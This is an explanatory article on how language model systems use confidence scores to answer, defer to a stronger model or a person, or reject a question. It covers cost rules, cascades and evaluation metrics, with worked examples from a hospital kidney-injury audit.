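# Using a language model's confidence to decide when it answers, defers to an expert or rejects a question

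## The choice between answering, deferring and rejecting

Confidence-based routing and rejection is a method for deciding what to do with an answer drafted by a large language model. The system gives each draft a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Based on the score, the system gives the answer, defers the question to an expert (a stronger model or a person), or rejects the question and falls back on a safe default, such as replying "I don't know" or taking no action. The method is most useful where a wrong answer does far more harm than a slow one or none at all, as in medicine and law. Most of the ideas behind it are decades older than language models.

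### One question, step by step

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing whether an AI system is fit to deploy. Its running example is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours of a CT scan, which is the kind of question hospitals ask when they audit old records. To answer it, a model has to establish the patient's baseline level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail), find the time of the scan and the later creatinine values, check that the patient was not already on long-term dialysis, and apply the clinical criteria.

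Suppose a hospital gives this job to a small model on its own machines, and can also consult a larger commercial model or a doctor. The small model drafts an answer, say "yes", and the system computes a confidence score for it. There are several ways to get this score. In the audit task of Chatrath and colleagues, the model states its confidence next to its verdict. Suppose the score is 0.62. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.8, below which the system does not give the model's own answer. The system therefore leaves the "yes" out of the audit report and must defer or reject the question instead.

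What happens to a low-confidence question depends on which other models or experts are available. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) tested two small open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four question sets, one of them from medical board exams. When a model's confidence score fell below a threshold, the question went to the much larger Llama-3-70B. In a second experiment, no larger model was available, and a low score counted as a rejection. A hospital that can use a larger model, a doctor or a safe default has a harder choice, because each option has a different cost and chance of a mistake. One common arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheaper model answers first and the system calls the next model only if confidence is low. In the hospital, the larger model would draft a second answer with its own score, and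 the doctor would see the case only if that score was also too low. The next section uses the costs to work out which option to choose.

### What a threshold buys

Two numbers describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers selective risk. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. Its 27-billion-parameter model picks from a list of candidate answers and gives a probability for its choice. Its results on a public leaderboard's sample from October 2026 were as follows.

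| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| none (all answers) | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

In the last row, the model without a threshold gets 185 out of every 1,000 questions wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers 560 and gets about 15 wrong, but roughly 270 of the 440 answers it withholds were correct. So even with a good score, a strict threshold withholds more right answers than wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 440 questions.

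If these questions all go to a larger model, the routing rate (the share of questions sent to that model) is 44%. Chuang and colleagues moved their threshold in small steps to take the routing rate from 0% (the small model alone) to 100% (the large model alone), and plotted accuracy at each step.

Coverage and selective risk are hard to interpret separately. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the second far more correct ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model better judges when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of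 questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random could reduce a system's count of wrong answers, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

### Two ways for a score to be good

A score is well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often such answers are correct, so about nine in ten answers given at 0.9 are right. Ranking ability is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. A model that is right 82% of the time and attaches 0.82 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which questions to defer or reject. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but keeps the order, so a threshold at half the old value selects the same answers.

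In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before answering, between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, learned from explanations written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths questions, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Never delegating would have been right slightly more often, 81.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct decision, raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

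The usefulness of a threshold tuned on past questions depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. An audit study by Chatrath and colleagues suggests how much this may matter. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases and looked for the rule that sent the fewest verdicts to a clinician while still meeting a reliability target of 76%. Alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed a human to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. With accuracy so close, the likeliest explanation is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a more reliable guide to its own mistakes. Both review rates look high for a target only a few points above what the systems achieved alone. This is partly because the test requires statistical support on cases held back from the tuning, so a system has to exceed the target by some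 margin.

### From damaged print to language models

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer dates to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on character recognition at Burroughs. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters hard to read. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) assigned a weight to each kind of outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and derived the system with the lowest expected total weight. The design had one channel for each character and another for rejection. Chow's 1970 paper gave the best rule for rejecting, with a threshold determined by the weights of the outcomes, and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

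Chow assumed that the statistics of the noise were known, but someone who trains a classifier has only a sample of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what trade-offs are possible in that case. They named the field selective classification and set out coverage and risk as a pair, much as researchers use them now. They also found that if a system must be guaranteed to make no errors, then in some cases it has to reject everything, even with simple linear classifiers.

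Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to modern image classifiers. They used the largest output of the network's final layer as the score, and noted that it need not be a true probability as long as it ranks predictions well. They replaced Chow's costs with an error rate the user would tolerate, because they thought it too hard to put a figure on, for example, an autopilot handing control back to the driver. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, they could hold the error at 2% while covering almost 60% of the images, counting a photo as correct when the right label was among the top five guesses.

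A threshold on the classifier's own confidence score is not always enough. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives a simple counterexample in which the data lie on a line and the best classifier splits the line at one point. A confidence threshold can then reject only a band around that point, where the classifier is least confident. But the cases worth rejecting may all lie at one end of the line, far from the split, where the classifier is confident and often wrong. The paper's solution is to train a second function, a rejector, together with the classifier. A language model can have the same problem if it is highly confident on a topic it gets badly wrong, and changing the threshold won't solve it.

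These methods penalize rejection or cap how often it happens, but they don't account for who handles the rejected cases. In most workplaces that is a person, who also makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the unpigmented kind. If the doctor who would take those cases is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They called the general problem learning to defer, and proved that the older kind of rejection is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every question. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then showed how to train a classifier and a rejector jointly from samples of an expert's decisions. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on the cases the expert gets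 wrong. Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extended this to several experts.

This research turned to language models in 2023 because of their prices. Fees for commercial models differed by as much as a factor of a hundred, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade to exploit the difference. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes how a small separate model reads the question and the draft answer and predicts whether the answer is good. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the next model in the chain gets the question. The cascade matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. It used the same mechanism as earlier work, but to save money, whereas the earlier aim was mostly to avoid errors.

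### What language models changed

An image classifier produces a number for each label in a fixed list, so every prediction comes with a confidence score. A language model writes text, and it spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer, such as "Yes, creatinine rose enough to meet the criteria" and "The patient did develop kidney injury". A low probability for one sentence may therefore reflect doubt about the phrasing rather than the diagnosis. For multiple-choice questions, Chuang and colleagues could use the probability of the single token (a word or piece of a word) that named the option. For free text, they had to average over all the tokens of the answer, which is a much rougher measure.

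Developers must either extract a confidence score from the model or train the model to produce one. They can extract a score by asking the model how sure it is, sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, or reading the network's internal activations. Chuang and colleagues instead trained the model to end each answer with a marker for confident or unconfident. GLiDE, by Allahyar and colleagues, works somewhat like a classifier. It chooses among at most 255 listed options in a single pass and writes no text. This gives clean probabilities, but only for questions whose possible answers someone can list beforehand.

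*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) observes that, with language models, the old question of when to seek help becomes one of when a weak model should escalate to a stronger one. The expert is then another model instead of a person, which makes deferral easier to study. A larger model can answer ten thousand test questions overnight, so a developer can measure in advance where it beats the smaller one. Few hospitals could ask their doctors to do the same. The change also makes it tempting to treat the larger model as always right, an assumption Madras and colleagues had warned against making about people.

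### Who decides to decline

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs for systems that can reject, based on how the rejector relates to the predictor. Each has a counterpart among language models. A separated rejector uses only the input, which it filters before any prediction, like a router that picks a model based on the question. A dependent rejector also uses the prediction, like a threshold on the score of a drafted answer. With an integrated rejector, the model itself can output "reject", as when a language model is trained to write "I don't know".

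A system can decline a question in two ways. The model itself can produce "I don't know", or it can produce an answer that the system around it withholds. These may look identical to the user, but withholding answers below a confidence threshold lets the operator adjust the system's caution without retraining the model. The same model can serve a cautious clinic with a threshold of 0.9 and a search tool with a threshold of 0.5. A model trained to decline learns its level of caution during training. Zhang and colleagues examined one such method, TruthRL, which rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Even when they retrained the model with different rewards for declining, its coverage, the share of questions it answered, barely changed.

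Zhang and colleagues found little sign that training makes a model better at choosing what to decline, which might have justified the loss of control. They compared TruthRL with the untrained starting model plus an outside threshold, at equal coverage, over three open models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong. With a strong confidence score, the figure for the outside threshold was 84.6%. TruthRL had a lower error rate because it answered better. They then trained models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold afterwards, which gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's. This approach won only 17 of 27 comparisons, and one of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so it would be rash to expect the same margin elsewhere. Still, the outside threshold did at least as well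 on average, and it can be adjusted after training.

A system can also let the model answer "indeterminate" and apply the confidence threshold to that answer. In the kidney audit, the model may return "yes", "no" or one of two forms of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous cases, and it states its confidence in whichever it picks. An "indeterminate" for missing data is correct if the record has no baseline creatinine, but wrong if the model overlooked the value. The system can therefore accept an "indeterminate" given with high confidence and send one given with low confidence to the clinician.

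## Which choice has the lowest expected cost

The hospital in the kidney example used a threshold of 0.8. The right threshold depends on the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error and, if an expert is available, on how good and how expensive that expert is.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs d whether or not the model's answer was right. If the answer is correct with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so answering is at least as good as rejecting when 1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on character recognition. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to d = 0.2, so it suits a hospital that considers one wrong answer as bad as five rejections.

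The rule doesn't require a precise value of p. With d = 0.2, it only matters whether p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that values of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets d vary by giving each input its own rejection cost, so each question has its own threshold. If d is above 0.5, a system should never reject a yes-or-no question, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

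### Adding an expert

Now suppose the system can also call an expert, who is correct with probability q and costs c per call. The expected costs are:

- answer: 1 − p
- defer: (1 − q) + c
- reject: d

The system takes the smallest. Here are three questions with c = 0.05 and d = 0.20.

| Model correct (p) | Expert correct (q) | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Cost of rejecting | Best choice |
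|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.20 | defer |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | reject |

In the last row, the model is probably wrong and the expert would do better, but deferring to the expert costs two and a half times as much as rejecting the question. Low confidence is a reason for the model not to answer, but it doesn't show that anyone else can.

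Deferring beats answering when q − p > c, and it beats rejecting when q > 1 − d + c. With these costs, deferring is never the best choice for a kind of question that the expert gets right less than 85% of the time. Deferring can be better than answering even when the model is confident. An answer with p = 0.85 passes Chow's threshold, but if the expert would be right 97% of the time, deferring has an expected cost of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for answering.

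This comparison treats the expert's answer as final. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses the same three kinds of cost, but any model in its cascades can also reject a question.

### When errors cost more

If an error costs L instead of 1 and c and d stay the same, the expected costs are L(1 − p) for answering, L(1 − q) + c for deferring and d for rejecting. The best choices for the same three questions change as follows.

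| Cost of an error (L) | Lowest p at which answering beats rejecting | p = 0.95, q = 0.97 | p = 0.60, q = 0.92 | p = 0.40, q = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | answer | defer | reject |
| 4 | 0.95 | defer | reject | reject |
| 10 | 0.98 | reject | reject | reject |

As the cost of an error, L, rises, the best choice for the question with p = 0.95 changes from answering to deferring to rejecting. Deferring becomes better than answering when the expert's fee is small compared with the harm it prevents. At L = 10, the expert's own 3% error rate gives deferring a higher expected cost than rejecting.

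Raising the penalty for wrong answers can sharply reduce the share of questions a language model answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) scores a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −κ and declining as 0, so answering is worthwhile when p, the probability of being right, is at least κ/(1 + κ). The method applies this threshold to a cautious lower estimate of p. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, a Llama model answered 54% of the questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5. When κ was 4, it answered only 16%, all of them correctly.

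Withholding a right answer may also be worse than withholding a wrong one. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with four payoffs, for accepting or withholding an answer that is right or wrong. If a is the gain from accepting a right answer instead of withholding it, and b is the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of accepting it, the best threshold is b/(a + b). When b is nine times a, for example, the threshold is 0.9. With Chow's costs, a is d and b is 1 − d, so the threshold is again 1 − d.

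Their example also shows why the numerical value of a score matters once costs fix the threshold. A score that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one separates them perfectly at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 the system accepts no answers. Training can use the same payoffs. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if p exceeds a requested threshold.

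### The optimal deferral rule

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies when a trained model should answer a question and when it should defer to a second trained model, where each deferral costs c. The total cost is the number of errors the first model makes on the questions it keeps, plus the number the second makes on the questions it receives, plus c for each deferral. If the first model is correct on a question with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected cost is 1 − p for answering and (1 − q) + c for deferring. The rule with the lowest expected total cost therefore defers exactly when q − p > c. Mozannar and Sontag had already proved this for c = 0.

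A limit on the number of deferrals leads to the same rule. If a doctor can review at most 10% of the cases, then under mild assumptions there is some value of c at which the rule defers exactly 10%, and no other rule makes fewer errors within the limit. A hospital that can't estimate the cost of a doctor's time can instead choose c based on how many cases its doctors have time to review.

In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, so any real system will sometimes choose wrongly. The expected extra cost of a deferral rule r compared with the optimal rule r* is

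E[(r − r*) · (p − q + c)],

where r and r* equal 1 when the rule defers and 0 when it doesn't, and E is the average over all questions. Questions on which the two rules agree add nothing. Where they disagree, the extra cost is the distance between q − p and c. In the earlier example, keeping the question with p = 0.60 and q = 0.92 costs an extra 0.27, while needlessly deferring the one with p = 0.95 and q = 0.97 costs an extra 0.03. Mistakes on close calls are cheap, so a system can do well with rough estimates if it gets the lopsided cases right.

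Most cascades defer when the first model's confidence is low, without estimating q. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a threshold on p gives the same accuracy as the optimal rule at every deferral rate if p and p − q put the questions in the same order. This is true, for example, when the expert is equally reliable on every question, because q is then a constant and subtracting it doesn't change the order. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar result for a small model that picks from a fixed list of answers. Under a mild assumption about how risk varies with confidence, the best policy is a separate confidence threshold for each answer.

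The condition fails for two of the questions in the example. If the system can defer only one of them and uses a threshold on p, it defers the question with p = 0.40. The expert raises the chance of a right answer by 0.15 on that question, but would raise it by 0.32 on the question with p = 0.60.

A language model's confidence score can likewise be a poor guide to which questions to defer when it mostly reflects how hard a question is for every model. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, simulated scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one nine times out of ten. When the scores reflected only the first model's own mistakes, deferring by score instead of at random improved accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. When they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, they spotted the first model's errors just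 as well, but deferring by score was 1.1 points worse than deferring at random because the later models also got many of the deferred questions wrong.

### Specialists, noisy labels and shifting data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which a threshold on the first model's confidence goes wrong, and proposed learning when to defer. Asking the second model for its confidence on every question would defeat the purpose of a cascade, so they trained a small neural network to predict the benefit of deferral from the first model's output alone. They tried three training targets:

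- whether only the second model was right (+1), only the first was right (−1), or neither had an advantage (0)
- the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to the true label
- the second model's top probability, from which the rule then subtracted the first model's.

The network had two hidden layers with 64 and 16 units, and learned from 5,000 or 10,000 images that neither model had trained on. All the experiments used image classifiers.

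The first situation is one where the expert is a specialist. A general image classifier could defer to a larger model trained on all of ImageNet's dog images (119 of the 1,000 classes) and a varying share of the rest. When the larger model had trained on all the other images too, using its confidence hardly helped. When it had trained on only 4% or 2% of them, deferring whenever the classifier's confidence was low sent the larger model many photographs it couldn't recognise, and a rule that took both models into account was clearly more accurate. The trained networks, which didn't have to consult the specialist, also did better than the confidence threshold, especially when few deferrals were allowed. The specialist sometimes had very high confidence on pictures that weren't of dogs, so a specialist's own confidence isn't always a safe guide.

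An expert that is less accurate overall can also be useful on some questions. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate of several judges judged each case first and passed its least confident cases to the others. For three kinds of hallucination, accuracy was highest when it passed on 20–30% of the cases. For another kind, passing on any share of the cases lowered accuracy.

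Noisy labels cause a different problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures. Neither model can be expected to do better than chance on those classes, so each deferral wastes a call to the larger model. The confidence threshold kept deferring these images, while the trained networks learned to stop deferring them and were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates. The same was true on a set of web images with a noise rate of 60%. A record with no baseline creatinine causes the same problem in the kidney audit. The small model's confidence should be low, but a larger model can't recover the missing value from the same record either. With a safe default available, the system should reject the question.

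In the last situation, the data change between training and use. The researchers trained two models with 500 pictures for each common class and only 50 for each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of both. The larger model did better on the rare classes. The network trained on which model was right learned to defer those classes to the larger model, and it beat the confidence threshold more clearly when more classes were rare. A hospital might see something similar if it trained its small model mostly on adults' records and then used it on children's.

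The trained rules also have weaknesses. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network trained on which model was right fitted its training images well but did badly on new ones. If nothing in the first model's output indicates where the second will fail, the best estimate of q is its average, and the trained rule becomes a confidence threshold again.

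### Trained rules with language models

Bouchard tested the first training target on eight language models, most of them from 2024, with five sets of questions. Each cascade used at most two models and was compared with the best single model available for the same budget. The table below gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best score of each type. The plain scores are calculated directly from the probabilities of the words the first model wrote. The other scores come from simple statistical models fitted to predict either whether the first model was right or how much the second would improve on it.

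| Questions | Plain confidence | Trained to predict whether the first model is right | Trained to predict the benefit of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.50 | 6.61 | 7.20 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 5.98 | 7.32 |

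Predicting the benefit worked better than predicting the first model's correctness on four of the five sets. It beat the best plain confidence score on three sets, by at most 0.7 points, and did worse on two. This comparison somewhat favors plain confidence, because its best score was chosen from five, while each trained type had only two. Still, the improvement is small compared with the gain from using a cascade.

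*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found no detectable benefit from fitting a rule to decide which of a small model's answers to defer to Gemma 4 31B-it, a larger open model, compared with deferring the answers that had the lowest top probability. At every deferral rate, the data were consistent only with the fitted rule doing between 0.48 percentage points worse and 0.41 points better. The small model rarely beat the large one, so there were few such examples for fitting the rule.

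These results fit the theory. General-purpose language models of different sizes are more like the generalist pair in the image experiments than the pair with a dog specialist, so a trained rule has little to correct. A trained rule should help more in, for example, a hospital choosing between a radiology model and a general one, though neither experiment tested such a pair.

### Leaving the arithmetic to the model

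A developer could also tell the model how many points each outcome gains or loses and let it decide. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A correct answer earned 1 point whoever gave it, and consulting an expert incurred a fixed penalty plus a penalty for waiting. The best policy is to consult when the model's confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus these penalties.

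The models didn't follow the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer lost half a point, whereas a wrong answer given alone scored zero. The models still asked for help in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a 4.3-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked for help more than half the time at the highest charge.

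The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but correctly worked out the better action from the accuracies and costs only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Giving them the expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But on science questions in the main setting, a table of those scores lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points.

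Applying the cost rule outside the model worked better. You et al. took the answers that eight models and a larger expert model had already given to 2,000 trivia questions, and used the rule to choose between them. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. Replacing the confidence for each question with each model's average accuracy worked just as well, so the gain came from handling the costs correctly, and the models' stated confidence in each answer added nothing. That may reflect these particular scores more than confidence in general, since one model's calibrated score was 0.516 on every question.

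### Pricing errors in medicine and law

To use the cost rule, someone must know the costs, estimate both p and q for each question, and express the harm of an error in the same units as a doctor's fee. No one in a hospital or a law firm can fully do any of these.

Rough estimates of the costs are often good enough. In the first example, the best choices for all three questions stay the same for any rejection cost between 0.13 and 0.50, so a hospital that knew only that a rejection is between a sixth and a half as bad as an error could still choose correctly. Poor estimates of p can do more damage. If an overconfident model reports 0.90 on the question where it is right 60% of the time, the system gives the answer at an expected cost of 0.40, when deferring would have cost 0.13. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls the exact probabilities that Chow's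 rule needs impossible to obtain in practice.

Estimating q is harder still when the expert is a person, and some systems avoid the problem by treating that person as never wrong. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a small model, a larger one and a human expert on general and medical exam questions. Their measure of risk counts errors only when the system answers by itself, and adds a fixed penalty for each case that reaches the human. They also assume that each answer is either right or wrong. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice exam, but less so for a treatment plan or a contract clause, where an answer can be partly right and two competent professionals may disagree.

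Accuracy doesn't measure how severe errors are. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that works for any measure of loss, under which the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the penalty for deferring. Suppose a model and a doctor are each wrong on 10% of a group of kidney cases, but the model's errors are all missed injuries, with a loss of 10 each, and the doctor's are all false alarms, with a loss of 1 each. A rule based on accuracy would never defer these cases, because the two error rates are equal. The expected losses per case are 1.0 for the model and 0.1 for the doctor, so the loss-based rule defers whenever c is at most 0.9.

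Someone still has to set costs such as the 10 and the 1. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tried to set an error cost for each of 15,000 questions, because a mistake in a practice algebra problem does little harm while a wrong medication dose can cause an overdose. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model converted these choices into an error cost L for each question, and people checked a selection. A right answer earns 1 and a needless refusal costs C, so the model should answer when p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L). With C at 2, the main value in the paper, an error cost of 5 gives a threshold of 0.50 and an error cost of 30 gives 0.90.

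These costs can change which model looks better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash only 61.7%, yet Gemini scored higher on overall utility, 0.82 to 0.73, partly because half the questions had no proper answer and Gemini declined far more of those. The method is of limited use to a hospital that needs to set its own costs. Comparing questions with one another can show that a dosing error is worse than an algebra error, but not how many hours of a pharmacist's time are worth spending to prevent one. The researchers had to choose the value of C themselves.

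The cost of an error often depends on facts outside the question. In an audit of old records, a wrong verdict on kidney injury slightly distorts a statistic. At the bedside, the same verdict could change a patient's treatment, and rejecting the question can also be dangerous if it delays care. A lawyer's mistake about a filing deadline may do no harm if the client files early, but the client could lose the whole claim by waiting until the last day. A system given only the question can't distinguish these cases, so the operator has to set the costs separately for each use. The hospital pays for the doctor's time while the patient suffers from the error, so adding the two costs together is as much an ethical decision as a calculation.

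Operators who would rather not decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a rejection can instead set a maximum selective risk (the error rate among answered questions), as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) works out the best strategy for that case. A maximum error rate is easier to explain to a hospital board, but it still implies a judgment about how much worse a wrong answer is. In the leaderboard results from Allahyar and colleagues, an operator who wanted an error rate below 3% could have used a threshold of 0.9. If the scores are well calibrated, choosing that threshold amounts to treating a wrong answer as ten times as bad as a rejection.

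## How routing and rejection are scored

A confidence threshold only helps if the confidence score is good. Researchers compare scores using several measures, and a system can do well on one and poorly on another. An example with ten answers is enough to show how the measures differ.

### A worked example

Suppose a small model answers ten questions and gets six right. An expert gets eight right, missing only the questions ranked 2nd and 9th by the small model's confidence.

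| Rank | Confidence | Small model | Expert | Selective risk if the system answers down to this rank | Correct out of 10 if it routes everything below this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | right | 0% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | wrong | 0% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | right | 0% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | right | 25% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | right | right | 20% | 8 |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | right | 17% | 8 |
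| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | right | 29% | 7 |
| 8 | 0.60 | right | right | 25% | 7 |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | wrong | 33% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | right | 40% | 6 |

Selective risk is 40% if the system answers every question and 20% if it answers only the five it is most confident about. Raising the threshold can also increase the risk, which is 17% for the top six answers but 25% for the top four. A large test set gives a smoother curve, though the low-coverage end always depends on few answers.

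### The risk–coverage curve

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For n answers sorted from most to least confident,

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n,

where rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers. Lower is better. The ten answers have an AURC of 0.189. Putting them in random order would give 0.40 on average, because the expected error rate would be 40% at every level of coverage.

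AURC depends on both how often the model is right and how well its score ranks the answers. To isolate the ranking, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines the excess AURC as the AURC minus the area the same answers would have if every right one ranked above every wrong one. In the example, a perfect ranking keeps the risk at zero for the first six answers and has an area of 0.113, so the excess is 0.076. For a large test set with error rate e, the area for a perfect ranking is about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

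The gap from a perfect ranking can also be measured at each level of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that with a perfect ranking, a model with overall accuracy a is 100% accurate up to coverage a, and a/c accurate at any higher coverage c. In the ten-answer example, accuracy at half coverage could be 100% but is only 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because both withheld answers are wrong. The average gap over all levels of coverage equals the excess AURC.

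### Counting pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time can both have an AUROC of 0.83.

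AUROC and AURC can disagree because AURC gives far more weight to confident errors. Among n answers, a wrong answer at rank j raises the selective risk at that rank and every later one, which adds (1/j + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. In the example, the error at rank 4 accounts for 58% of the AURC.

This weighting can make the worse of two systems look better. Compare these two sequences of right (R) and wrong (W) answers:

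- W R R R R R W R W W has 60% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.71 and an AURC of 0.372.
- R R R W W W W W R R has 50% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.60 and an AURC of 0.340.

The second system is less accurate and ranks its answers less well, yet has the better AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method was more accurate and ranked its answers better than another but had a worse AURC, largely because of four of its 446 errors. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so AURC may also magnify labelling mistakes.

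Their alternative divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, instead of only those answered, and averages this over all levels of coverage. For a model with accuracy a, this gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

The ten answers in the table have an AUGRC of 0.12, compared with 0.08 for a perfect ranking and 0.20 for a random one. For the two sequences above, the values are 0.15 and 0.225, so the better system now has the better score. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of the six image datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

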